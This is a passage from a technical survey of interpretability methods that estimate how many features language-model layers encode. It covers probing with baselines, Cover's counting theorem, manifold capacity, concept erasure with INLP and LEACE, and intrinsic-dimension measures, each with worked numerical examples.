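None of these controls prevents a probe from reading a different feature that is correlated with its target. Suppose that "contains code" and "mentions a programming language" are each true of half the texts in a dataset and agree on 90 per cent of them. A layer stores only the first. A probe for the second feature can read the first one instead and reach 90 per cent accuracy. The uncertainty that remains is

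−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

so the layer has 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of usable information about a feature that it does not store. With any accuracy threshold below 90 per cent, the count is two.

The conditional probing method of Hewitt and colleagues, described earlier, can expose this double counting. It measures how much the activations X add to a baseline B:

I_V(X → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, X)

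As before, H_V is the lowest average loss within the chosen class of probes. If the baseline is the label of the first feature, the results for the second are:

| Layer stores | Without baseline | Given the first feature |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first feature | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| Both features | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |

If the layer stores both features, both belong in the count, but together they provide 1.47 bits and not 2.

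For a longer list, a researcher could add one feature at a time and condition on those already counted, but the count can then depend on the order. If the layer stores only "contains code" but the researcher starts with "mentions a programming language", that feature contributes 0.53 bits and "contains code" adds another 0.47, so the count is still two. Starting with the feature that has the most usable information avoids the error here, though not in every case.

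Conditioning each feature on all the others makes the count independent of order but can make it too low. In the earlier example of "tennis", "golf" and "tennis or golf", any two features determine the third, so every conditional result is 0 and the count is 0. Adding the features one at a time gives a count of two, which is the number of values that are free to vary.

The baseline can also be the embedding, as in Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, or the activations of an earlier layer. A feature then counts only if a probe can extract information about it from the later layer that it could not extract from the baseline.

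A simpler check is to test the probe on texts in which the two features agree only half the time. A probe that actually reads "contains code" would then score 50 per cent on the other feature. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) applies a related check to probes on the middle layers of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Each probe was nearly perfect on its own concept and no better than chance on the others.

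### Studies of many properties

None of the studies below that train probes at every layer carries out the whole procedure or reports how many features are readable at each layer. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* covers the most properties. Its language experiments include 24 text-classification tasks in 31 languages and nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Probes at eight locations in every layer give more than 54,000 evaluations in total.

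The language results are mostly averages over tasks. In the final residual stream, average accuracy ranged from 55.5 to 61.5 per cent across the nine models. At 60 per cent depth, it was between 1.1 points lower and 1.3 points higher. An average can stay the same while some tasks become easier and others harder, so these figures do not give a count. Even the best fixed location the study proposes, the second normalisation step at 60 per cent depth, beat the final residual stream in only 78 per cent of the 216 model-task combinations.

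The best depth also depends on the test data. In the same study's experiments with image models, the best layer was earlier when the test images were more corrupted.

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, covered fewer properties but took more care with the examples. They probed for the concepts of ambition, investigation, democracy and envy at every layer of seven models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. A language model wrote 8,296 to 15,350 examples per concept, in pairs of short texts with the same sentence structure, one with the concept and one without it. They fitted five probes per layer from different random starting points, and also fitted probes to randomised labels and randomised inputs. Probes with fewer than 80 weights still reached good accuracy, so probe size is less likely to explain their success.

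The table combines these results with those of *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), which follows four concepts through all layers of two small models.

| Property | Models | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|
| 24 text-classification tasks, averaged | Nine models from three families | Best at 50 to 70 per cent of depth |
| Ambition, investigation, democracy, envy | Llama-3-8B | Near guessing in the last token's embedding, well above it in every later layer |
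| Truthfulness | Gemma-2-2B | Strongest in the middle |
| Toxicity and sentiment | Gemma-2-2B | Consolidate in later layers |
| Reasoning | Gemma-2-2B | Weak from layer 6 to 14, recovers at layer 15 |

The rows use different scores and datasets, so adding up the properties readable at a given depth would not give a meaningful total. Probes on some diffusion language models already detected sentiment at layer 0, which shows that a feature can be readable long before it is strongest.

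### Features from the signs of coordinates

A method that needs no trained probes gives much larger feature counts. *Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla, 2026, Amazon Web Services) runs each token in a model's vocabulary through the model separately and keeps only the sign of each coordinate of the activation vector. It defines a feature as a set of coordinates, each with an expected sign.

For a known category, such as animals, the method starts with 50 example tokens. Let p⁺ be the share of these tokens for which a coordinate is positive, and p⁻ the corresponding share of other tokens. If positive values indicate the category, the coordinate's score is

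(1 + p⁺ − p⁻) / 2

A coordinate that is positive for 80 per cent of animal tokens and 30 per cent of others scores 0.75, the minimum for inclusion in the feature. The method then rates any token by the share of the feature's coordinates that have the expected sign. This is a linear readout of the signs but not of the activations, because taking the sign is non-linear.

The paper's figure of 1,500 features comes from a search without categories. Nalagatla picked a random token, found the 20 tokens whose coordinates had the most similar signs, and kept the coordinates that had the same sign in all of them. He accepted the result as a feature if it responded to a small, coherent set of tokens. He tried 1,500 starting tokens in each of four language models, and all of them passed, so the figure is the number of attempts. Nalagatla acknowledges that he has not determined the full count. On networks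 with random weights, the same search succeeded for none of 200 starting tokens in two models and one of 200 in a third, so the features reflect training.

*The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026), a revised version of the paper, searches from every token in turn and splits each neighbourhood into smaller groups. For "France", one group contains Paris in several languages and another contains neighbouring countries. The search produces eight catalogues, two per model, each with between 37,327 and 682,323 concepts.

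These totals depend heavily on the rule for merging duplicates. Two groups count as one concept only if they share at least 90 per cent of their combined tokens. A typical group in the largest catalogue has 18 tokens. Two such groups with 17 tokens in common share 17 of 19, or 89 per cent, so they remain separate concepts. Many near-duplicates could therefore remain, even though Nalagatla and colleagues report an average overlap of 0.000 between concepts. If each of the 682,323 concepts had 100 near-copies with an overlap of 0.89, the average over all pairs would still be only 0.0001. For one experiment, the researchers merged a catalogue down to 16,000 concepts to match the size of a sparse autoencoder.

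The totals also rise with vocabulary size. Mistral 7B has about 32,000 tokens and 81,006 concepts in its residual stream, while Qwen 3.5-4B has about 248,000 tokens and 682,323 concepts. Across the four models, concepts per token range only from 1.6 to 2.8. Qwen3-32B is twice as wide as Qwen 3.5-4B, but with its smaller vocabulary it has fewer than half as many concepts. The catalogues mainly count groups of similar tokens and leave out most properties of whole texts, such as whether a text contains a question.

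Both versions of the paper argue that d coordinates give 3ᵈ − 1 possible features, because a feature can require each coordinate to be positive, require it to be negative, or ignore it. For d = 2, this gives eight features. But two coordinates have only four combinations of signs, so two bits determine the values of all eight. The formula counts the features that can be defined, most of which cannot vary independently.

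The two versions report totals per layer for a fixed list of 175 hand-picked categories (171 for Mistral). The table shows how many of these categories have at least one coordinate scoring 0.75 or more.

| Depth | Gemma 3 4B, first version | Gemma 3 4B, revised | Mistral 7B, first version | Mistral 7B, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 63 | 175 | 165 | 171 |
| One half | 50 | 175 | 170 | 171 |
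| Three quarters | 114 | 175 | 171 | 168 |
| Last layer | 137 | 175 | 171 | 169 |

In the first version, Gemma's count fell from 153 in the embedding to 50 in the middle and then partly recovered. In the revised version, it is 175 at every depth listed. One change is that the revised experiments put a beginning-of-text marker before each token. If this caused the difference, the apparent loss of features in the middle layers was a product of the unusual input, which lacked the marker.

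The count also depends on the threshold. In the first version, 114 of the 175 categories reached 0.75 at layer 25 of Gemma, but all of them would have passed at 0.68, the threshold that corresponds to beating 95 per cent of random sets of tokens. The criterion also uses only the best single coordinate. A trained linear probe, which can combine coordinates, reached an average AUC of 0.9997 on the 175 categories, so a count with trained probes would probably have been close to 175. Some categories are also nested, such as "bird" within "animal", and neither version corrects for the overlap.

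Nalagatla and colleagues searched for concepts without using categories, so their counts at each depth were not limited by a list of 175. Starting from the same tokens at every layer, they found many concepts near the embedding, the fewest at 22 to 33 per cent of depth, and more again in later layers, in all four models. These are counts of token groups under one merging rule. The revised paper's control with random weights does not show how much of the profile comes from training, because it covers only single layers and its comparison scores for trained models match the first version's set-up.

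## How many labellings a linear probe can separate at each depth

A second approach needs no list of features, unlike a catalogue of probes. It takes a fixed set of activation vectors and counts how many of the possible two-class labellings a linear probe can reproduce. In the one-dimensional example from the introduction, a probe could reproduce 6 of the 8 labellings. Most such labellings match no recognisable property of the text, so the count does not measure how many features a probe can read.

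### Cover's counting theorem

Thomas Cover published the general formula in 1965. It gives C(N, d), the number of labellings of N points in d dimensions that some boundary through the origin separates. The formula assumes that the points are in general position, which means that every set of d or fewer points is linearly independent.

Now add one more point. Every separable labelling of the first N points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if one of its boundaries can pass through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. A boundary through both the origin and the new point can only use the d − 1 dimensions perpendicular to the line between them. The number of labellings that extend in both ways is therefore C(N, d − 1), and

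C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1)

A single point has two labellings. In one dimension the only boundary is the origin itself, which again allows two. From these starting values the rule gives

C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. A probe with a free threshold has one more weight, which acts on a coordinate that always equals 1, so d becomes d + 1. Three points on a line then have 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 separable labellings, as in the introduction. The four inputs of the exclusive-or example have 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 out of 16, and the two missing ones are the exclusive-or and its opposite.

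Dividing the number of separable labellings by the total, 2ᴺ, gives the share that a probe can separate. This share equals the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most d − 1 heads. If N is no larger than d, the probability is 1, so a probe can separate every labelling. If N = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, and at most d − 1 heads means fewer heads than tails, so the probability is 1/2.

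For d = 4,096, a probe can therefore separate half of all labellings of 8,192 points (8,194 with a free threshold). The separable share falls abruptly, from 98 per cent for 8,000 points to 1 per cent for 8,400, because the number of heads in that many coin tosses is usually close to its average.

The formula contains only N and d, so it gives the same answer at every layer where the points are in general position. The points can fail to be in general position at the embedding, where texts that end in the same token may share a last-token vector. At other layers, any change with depth in what a probe can separate has to come from labels that are not random.

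### Perfectly separable training sets

In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how often real training sets are separable. They used six datasets with yes-or-no labels at each of 28 layers, for a total of 168 dataset-layer pairs. For each pair, they rescaled the activations and fitted a linear support vector machine, a classifier that maximizes the margin around its boundary. They tried three heavy penalties on errors and marked the pair as separable if any fit made no training errors.

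Gao and colleagues found 152 separable pairs. The perceptron, a simpler algorithm, found a separating boundary for 144. Many fits ended with convergence warnings, so they treat the result as a diagnostic, not proof. The warnings mainly cast doubt on the 16 failures, because a fit with no training errors has already found a boundary.

The 152 successes come from six labels, each tested at 28 layers, so they are evidence for at most six features, and weak evidence even for those. The table lists the number of layers at which each label was separable alongside the held-out accuracy of the study's own probe, a logistic regression with a tuned penalty on large weights. The accuracies are for the best layer of each of six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models.

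| Dataset | Separable layers out of 28 | Held-out accuracy, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm in headlines | 28 | 90–96% |
| Sentiment | 26 | 93–95% |
| Statements about cities | 26 | 99–100% |
| Hate speech | 26 | 74–79% |
| Common claims | 24 | 72–75% |
| CounterFact (factual statements) | 22 | 80–91% |

The city statements and the hate-speech posts are separable at the same number of layers, but probes are almost always right on new city statements and wrong on at least a fifth of new hate-speech posts. Cover's theorem explains how this can happen. If a training set has fewer than about twice as many examples as the layer has dimensions, a probe can usually separate it even with random labels. For a larger set, separability would show that the labels are related to the activations. Repeating the test with shuffled labels would show whether a probe can separate these training sets whatever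 their labels.

When a training set is separable, many boundaries fit it equally well, and the penalty determines which one the probe learns. Without a penalty, logistic regression has no best finite solution on such data, because lengthening a weight vector that separates the data keeps reducing the loss. Gao and colleagues refitted probes after dropping a random 20 per cent of the training data. The median similarity between the resulting directions was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with a fixed one.

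The ratio of examples to dimensions also affects held-out accuracy. Gao and colleagues varied the number of training examples in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, and predicted the accuracy from a formula based on this ratio. The median rank correlation between predicted and measured accuracy was 0.86. That figure is optimistic, because each correlation covers only six sample sizes and uses the penalty that made it highest.

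### Shattering dimensionality

Neuroscientists use a related measure, called shattering dimensionality, on brain recordings. An experiment might have eight conditions, such as combinations of a stimulus, a response and a context, with many noisy recordings of each. There are 2⁷ − 1 = 127 ways to split eight conditions into two groups, and 35 of them put four conditions on each side. For each split, the researcher fits a linear readout and tests it on held-out recordings. Shattering dimensionality is the share of splits that a linear readout can decode or, in a common variant, the average accuracy over the balanced splits.

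The exclusive-or example has four conditions and therefore seven splits. A probe on the two original axes decodes six of them, all except the exclusive-or. Once the later layer writes the exclusive-or on the third axis, a probe decodes all seven, so shattering dimensionality rises from 6/7 to 1.

In a wide layer, the measure easily reaches its maximum. If the averages of the eight conditions differ along seven independent directions, every split is decodable apart from noise, and a language model has thousands of dimensions. With more conditions, there are too many splits to test them all. For example, 33 grammatical categories can be split in about 4.3 billion ways. The layer profiles below use a measure that addresses both problems by sampling splits at random and reducing the number of dimensions until half of the sampled splits can no longer be decoded.

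### Manifold capacity

In this literature, a manifold is the cloud of activation vectors that belong to one group, such as all occurrences of the word "market". A labelling gives every vector in a cloud the same sign. Manifold capacity is

α = P / N

where P is the number of groups and N is the number of dimensions at which a probe can separate half of all random labellings of the groups. Mamou, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, estimate it by bisection:

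1. Draw 20 activation vectors for each of the P groups.
2. Choose a number of dimensions N and project all the vectors onto N random directions.
3. Assign a random sign to each group, check whether a linear boundary separates the two signs, and repeat for 51 assignments.
4. If more than half of the assignments are separable, reduce N. If fewer are, increase it.
5. Stop when the share is within 0.05 of one half, or after 100 rounds.

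For example, if 80 groups need 200 dimensions, the capacity is 0.4. Mamou and colleagues base their layer profiles on a formula from statistical physics that predicts the capacity from the shape of the clouds. The two methods agreed closely.

Cover's theorem gives two reference values for the capacity. If every cloud shrinks to a single point, the capacity is 2. If each cloud consists of l unrelated points, a linear probe can separate P × l = 2N points in total, so the capacity is 2/l, or 0.04 with 50 vectors per group. The capacity was close to this value for groups that Mamou and colleagues formed by shuffling the labels.

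Three properties of the clouds determine where the capacity falls:

- **Radius** is the size of a cloud relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. Larger clouds are harder to keep on one side of a boundary.
- **Dimension** is the number of directions along which the points closest to the boundary spread out.
- **Centre correlation** is the average similarity between the directions of the clouds' centres.

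The effect of dimension is easiest to calculate for clouds that extend very far along D directions each. A boundary can avoid cutting through them only if the probe's weight vector is perpendicular to all P × D directions. This leaves N − PD dimensions, in which each cloud looks like a point. By Cover's theorem, P = 2(N − PD), and therefore

α = 2 / (2D + 1)

This value is 0.67 for D = 1 and 0.095 for D = 10. Clouds of moderate size have values between this one and 2.

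Centre correlation matters because clouds whose centres lie in similar directions from the origin are closer together. Two centres at a distance of 10 from the origin are 14.1 apart if they are uncorrelated but only 4.5 apart at a correlation of 0.9. Clouds of a given radius are much more likely to overlap at the smaller separation.

### Words and grammatical categories in BERT

Mamou and colleagues grouped activation vectors from the 12-layer BERT by word, part of speech, semantic tag, type of named entity and depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. They used about 50 vectors per group and averaged over five samples. Because BERT learns by predicting masked words from their context, they measured every layer twice, once with the word masked and once with it visible.

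| Groups | Word masked | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| 80 frequent words | Capacity rises with depth | Falls steeply |
| 33 parts of speech | Rises | Falls |
| 61 semantic tags | Rises | Falls slightly |
| Named-entity tags | Rises | Nearly constant |
| 22 depths in the grammatical tree | Falls | Nearly constant |

At a masked position, the embedding contains nothing about the missing word, but the last layer has to predict it, so capacity for words has to grow between the two. Radius, dimension and centre correlation all fell as it grew. In an untrained copy of BERT, capacity at masked positions fell with depth, so the architecture alone does not produce the increase.

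At a visible position, the embedding already separates the words perfectly. Later layers add context, which makes two occurrences of the same word less alike. Capacity fell by about 0.6 for words. It fell by only 0.06 for semantic tags, because context helps determine the tag. RoBERTa, ALBERT, DistilBERT and the first GPT model showed similar trends.

Depth in the grammatical tree behaved differently from the other groups. If a layer arranges these depths in order along one direction, regression can predict them easily. But random splits are then hard to separate linearly, since a split might put depths 1, 4 and 9 on one side and the rest on the other. A layer can therefore have a low capacity for tree depth even when a linear probe predicts depth very well.

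For parts of speech at visible positions, probe accuracy and capacity can move in opposite directions. Mamou and colleagues found that capacity fell with depth. Accuracy rose with depth when they trained probes on 80 per cent of the data, as in earlier work, but fell when they trained on only 10 per cent. Description length would reflect this difference.

Plots of ambiguous words suggest an explanation. In the first layer, the vectors for one word lie close together whatever its part of speech. In later layers, the word's noun and verb uses move apart, but the vectors for the whole vocabulary also spread out. A probe with enough examples can learn the separation within each word, while the overall spread lowers capacity. To test this, Mamou and colleagues selected 25 words with at least three parts of speech, such as "back" and "close". For these words, capacity for parts of speech rose with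 depth, most strongly in the middle layers. For the same tags in the same model, capacity therefore rose or fell with depth depending on which words were sampled.

### Effects of a prompt

*The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues, 2025) measured how the prompt changes capacity at each layer. Another language model wrote the test sentences, each labelled for sentiment, topic and intent, with five categories per label. The prompt contained the sentence alone, the sentence with an instruction listing the categories, or the sentence with solved examples.

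At the last token, from which the model predicts its answer, an instruction raised capacity for the sentiment categories from layer 8 through the final layers, and solved examples raised it further. Solved examples also changed the average of the sentence's own token vectors, mainly in the early and middle layers. An instruction had no comparable effect on that average.

Higher capacity did not always mean better answers. With five or fewer examples, the model was less accurate than with an instruction, although its last-token capacity was higher. Accuracy with five examples ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6 depending on the examples chosen, yet the layer profiles of the best and worst runs were nearly identical. When Kirsanov and colleagues consistently swapped the category names in the examples, so that "Joy" stood for anger, capacity stayed as high as with the correct names, but the model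 answered badly. They attribute these failures to the final readout being misaligned with the separation the layers provide.

### Reasoning over layers and over generated text

A model that writes out intermediate steps runs its layers again for every new token, so capacity can change over the text as well as with depth. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) tracks capacity across both. The main task was to evaluate nested logical expressions with 31 operations, which are longer versions of expressions like "(True and False) or (True xor True)". Ministral 3 8B Reasoning solved 254 of 256 expressions when it worked through them in a fixed format, but only 59 per cent when it had to answer immediately.

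For each operation, Chun and colleagues split the 256 activation vectors at a given layer and point in the text into two groups, according to whether the operation's correct result was true or false. They then estimated the number N* of random dimensions in which a linear boundary can separate the groups. With two groups, the capacity is 2/N*.

At layer 20, capacity for an operation peaked just before the model wrote the result, then fell almost to the level of random labels. It rose again to a smaller peak when a later operation required the result. This second peak remained when the model wrote asterisks in place of the logical expression, so it does not merely reflect words that the model is about to repeat.

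Capacity first rose in layers 13 to 15, while the model was setting up the operation, and the rise reached all layers just before the result. Afterwards, capacity stayed high in the early layers, dropped in the middle ones, and was low in layers 16 to 32. The held-out accuracy of linear probes on the same vectors changed much less, staying above 90 per cent in the later layers while the model worked on the next two operations.

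The peaks also appeared in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and in gpt-oss-20b, which solved only 78 per cent of the expressions. They appeared again when Ministral checked applicants described in prose against eligibility rules, both in a fixed format and in free text. All these tasks break down into a known tree of small decisions, and Chun and colleagues leave unresolved whether open-ended reasoning shows the same pattern.

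They interpret high probe accuracy as a sign that the model has retained a result, and high capacity as a sign that the result is ready for use in computation. On this view, the model makes a result separable when it is needed and then frees the space for the next one. As evidence, they report a correlation of 0.72 between capacity for a needed result and the model's attention to the position where it computed that result.

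But capacity can be low even if a later layer could easily read the result. Suppose 256 activation vectors store a label as +1 or −1 on one axis and unrelated random values of about 10 on 100 other axes. A probe can learn to read the label's axis and ignore the rest. A random projection mixes all the axes, so the label makes little difference to any of the new coordinates. Separating the two labels then takes nearly all 101 dimensions, so the capacity is about 2/101 = 0.02, almost the same as for labels unrelated to the activations.

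A fall in capacity shows that the result accounts for less of the variation between activation vectors. Later layers may still be able to use the result, because their learned weights can pick out one axis just as a probe can.

### Differences between the measures

The three studies measure capacity over different sets of labellings. Mamou and colleagues average over random splits of 22 to 80 groups, Kirsanov and colleagues use the five categories of one task, and Chun and colleagues use only the correct split. Capacity values also depend on the number of vectors per group. In the BERT study, unstructured groups of 50 vectors would give 2/50 = 0.04. In the study of reasoning, which has about 128 vectors in each class, unstructured groups would give 2/128 = 0.016, so 0.04 would be two and a half times the baseline. Only the shape of each profile can be compared across the studies, and even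 that depends on the choice of groups.

Multiplying a layer's capacity by its width gives a total number of groups, which can exceed the number in the data. When Mamou and colleagues trained BERT further to label parts of speech, capacity for these labels rose from 0.09 to 0.24 between the first and the fiftieth update. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.04 to 0.87. In BERT's 768 dimensions, these capacities correspond to about 69 and 181 groups, but the experiment included only 33 parts of speech. The rest are hypothetical groups with the same radius, dimension and centre correlation as the real ones, so the totals don't measure how many other properties of the text a probe could read.

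### Gains for some labels and losses for others

Capacity rises when groups become tighter, vary along fewer directions, or move further apart. Tighter groups can make other features harder to read. In the extreme case, a layer could map all nouns to one point, all verbs to another, and so on. Capacity for parts of speech would then reach its maximum of 2, but no probe could tell "market" from "company", since both would have the same activation vector. If capacity rises only because the groups' centres are better spread, other features can stay readable, because the differences within each group can survive.

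When Mamou and colleagues trained BERT on parts of speech, capacity at visible positions also rose for words, semantic tags, named entities and depth in the grammatical tree, none of which the training had targeted. At masked positions, capacity rose slightly for most groups but fell for words and named entities. Kirsanov and colleagues likewise report that prompting a model for one task can help or interfere with its representation of another, even though its weights stay the same.

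## Independent directions and effective dimension at each depth

Successful probes can overlap. In the tennis and golf example, three probes succeeded although only two values were free to vary. Researchers avoid this problem by counting dimensions instead of features. They either remove a feature from the activations and count how many directions they had to delete, or ignore individual features and measure how many directions the activations vary along.

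### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, wanted to remove sensitive information, such as gender, from vector representations of text. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows for a yes-or-no feature:

1. Fit a linear classifier with weight vector w to predict the feature.
2. Replace every activation vector x with x − (w · x / |w|²) w. This deletes the component along w, so the classifier now gives every input the same score.
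3. Fit a new classifier to the changed vectors, and repeat until no classifier beats always guessing the more common label.

The weight vectors from different rounds are orthogonal, so n rounds with one weight vector each remove at most n dimensions. If a feature has K classes, each classifier has K weight vectors and one round can remove up to K dimensions.

In an experiment on GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100 to 49.3 per cent. Accuracy was 54.4 per cent after 10 rounds, compared with 80.7 per cent after removing 10 hand-picked directions such as the difference between "he" and "she". After all 35 rounds, a network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85 per cent accuracy, so the vectors still held much of the information in a non-linear form. For BERT's representations of short biographies, Ravfogel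 and colleagues used 300 classifiers. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions span the gender subspace.

### Erasure in one step

The number of rounds greatly overstates how many directions must be removed. Belrose and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that linear predictors of a feature do no better than a constant predictor, under every convex loss, exactly when all the feature's classes have the same average activation vector. If the averages are equal, convexity ensures that replacing each activation vector with its class average cannot increase a linear predictor's loss, and the predictor then gives every class the same output. If the averages differ, adding a small weight along the difference to the best constant predictor lowers its log loss.

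A yes-or-no feature has only two class averages, which differ by a single vector Δ. Deleting one direction is therefore always enough, and K classes need at most K − 1. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) finds the deletion that changes the activations least:

1. Subtract the overall average x̄ and rescale the activations so that their variance is the same in every direction.
2. Delete the directions along which the class averages differ.
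3. Undo the rescaling and add x̄ back.

If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and has an inverse, the result for a yes-or-no feature is

r(x) = x − Δ · [Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x̄)] / [Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ]

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a yes-or-no feature is true of half the inputs. The first coordinate averages +1 when the feature is present and −1 when it is absent, and the second averages 0 in both cases. Both coordinates contain normally distributed noise with a variance of 1, and the noise terms have a correlation of 0.8.

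The class averages differ only along (1, 0), but the best probe has weights (1, −0.8) because it uses the second coordinate to cancel some of the noise in the first. INLP deletes the probe's direction, leaving vectors along (0.8, 1), where the class averages are still 1.25 apart. A second round has to delete this direction too, which leaves no dimensions.

| Method | Result for (x₁, x₂) | Average squared change | Accuracy of a new probe |
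|---|---|---|---|
| None | (x₁, x₂) | 0 | 95% |
| INLP, one round | Component along (0.8, 1) | 0.83 | 68% |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 | 50% |
| Deleting the direction (1, 0) | (0, x₂) | 2 | 50% |
| LEACE | (0.8x₂, x₂) | 1.36 | 50% |

LEACE replaces the first coordinate with the best prediction of its noise that can be made from the second coordinate, and leaves the second unchanged. INLP takes two rounds here to remove a feature that occupies one direction.

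The same thing happens in more dimensions. If the probes are fitted by least squares, the weight vector in round n is a weighted sum of Σ⁻¹Δ, Σ⁻²Δ and so on up to Σ⁻ⁿΔ, where Σ is now the covariance of the noise. INLP finishes when these vectors can be combined to give Δ. The principal axes are the perpendicular directions in which the noise is uncorrelated, and INLP takes as many rounds as there are different noise variances among the axes along which the class averages differ. In the example, the principal axes are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with variances of 1.8 and 0.2, so INLP takes two rounds. In a layer with 4,096 different variances, a single yes-or-no feature could take 4,096 rounds, although on a finite sample the probes would soon become hard to distinguish from chance.

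In experiments, too, far fewer directions are enough. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that deleting only the direction between the class averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. Belrose and colleagues removed information about 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT. LEACE deleted 17 of its 768 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 and a classifier could still predict the tags better than chance.

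The choice of method also changed which layers appeared to matter most. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer at a time and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting masked words. The damage was greatest at layer 6 with INLP, but with LEACE it was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11. Since INLP deletes almost half of the dimensions, its effect at layer 6 may have little to do with parts of speech.

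A few directions can still have a large effect on a model's loss. When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69.

INLP and LEACE also have different criteria for success. In the exclusive-or example, both classes have the average (1/2, 1/2), so nothing needs erasing by the LEACE criterion. But a probe with a threshold still gets 75 per cent of the inputs right, so INLP's accuracy criterion isn't met. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUC, which can stay above chance when the class averages are equal.

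To erase a list of features, LEACE deletes as many dimensions as the differences between all their class averages span. This number is two for "tennis", "golf" and "tennis or golf", and it can never exceed d, however long the list. But it reveals little about how layers differ, because a very weak difference counts as much as a strong one. The 18 tags have 18 averages at every layer, and the differences between them span 17 dimensions unless some of the averages line up.

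### Three measures of effective dimension

Measures of effective dimension describe the activations as a whole. Two of them use the variances λ₁, …, λ_d along the principal axes of the activations, which are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The participation ratio is

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes effective dimension as the number of equally active dimensions that would reproduce the spectrum. It equals the activation dimension d if all variances are the same and 1 if the activations vary along a single line.

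The entropy-based effective rank treats each axis's share of the total variance, pᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + … + λ_d), as a probability:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

For the variances 4, 2, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is 8² / (16 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 64/22 = 2.91. Their shares of the total variance are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which have an entropy of 1.75 bits, so the effective rank is 2^1.75 = 3.36. Some researchers calculate the shares from the square roots of the variances, which gives an effective rank of 3.83.

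| Variances | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| 400, 2, 1, 1 | 1.02 | 1.07 |

The last row is the second row with one axis stretched by a factor of 10. Both measures fall almost to 1, but a linear probe reads the stretched layer exactly as well as before, because it can divide its weight on that axis by 10. So neither measure can set a limit on what linear probes read.

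Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the activations locally. A circle in a plane has a participation ratio of 2 but an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one angle gives the position of every point. The TwoNN estimator uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each activation vector to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the density is locally constant in D dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows as r^D. The ratio r₂/r₁ then exceeds t with probability t^(−D), and the average of its logarithm is 1/D. For N points, the estimate is

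D = N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

In 20 dimensions, the second neighbour is on average only about 5 per cent further away than the first.

Other estimators use more neighbours. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) averages ln(r₂₀/rⱼ) over the first 19 neighbours j of every point and takes the inverse. GRIDE, a generalisation of TwoNN, compares the distances to the k-th and 2k-th neighbours. The choice of k matters because noise dominates at very short distances and the curvature of the data distorts the result at long ones.

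### Peaks in intrinsic dimension

*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo et al., 2023) applied TwoNN to protein and image transformers, representing each input by the average of its token vectors. In three ESM-2 protein models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters, intrinsic dimension peaked at about 20, 25 and 32 in the first third of the network. It then fell to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half of the layers, and rose again near the end towards its value at the input.

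In three sizes of iGPT, an image model, intrinsic dimension peaked at about 25, 28 and 32. It then fell to 22 at around 40 per cent of depth, and the two larger models had a second, shallower peak near the end. Before training, the profile was flat. Proteins of the same family and images of the same category were most often neighbours after the first peak, where the dimension was low. Valeriani and colleagues therefore recommend these layers for other tasks.

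Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found a peak in language models too, but linked it to meaning in the opposite way. They studied five models with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, using the last-token vectors of 20-token sequences from three text collections. Their GRIDE estimates of intrinsic dimension were in the tens. In four of the models, the peak began at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had a second, usually smaller peak near the last layer.

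The peak reflects both training and the structure of the text. It grew during Pythia's training, and shuffling the words kept the dimension low at every layer. Models whose peak started at an earlier layer also tended to predict the next token better (a rank correlation of 0.65 between starting layer and prediction error, across combinations of model and text collection).

Cheng and colleagues also trained small non-linear probes at each layer. The probes' accuracy at detecting swapped words and incoherent sentences levelled off during the peak and stayed roughly constant as the intrinsic dimension fell. Sentence length became harder to read from around the start of the peak. The words in a sentence were hard to read during the peak but became easier again afterwards. Even among these few properties, therefore, the layer with the highest dimension is not the one where the most are readable.

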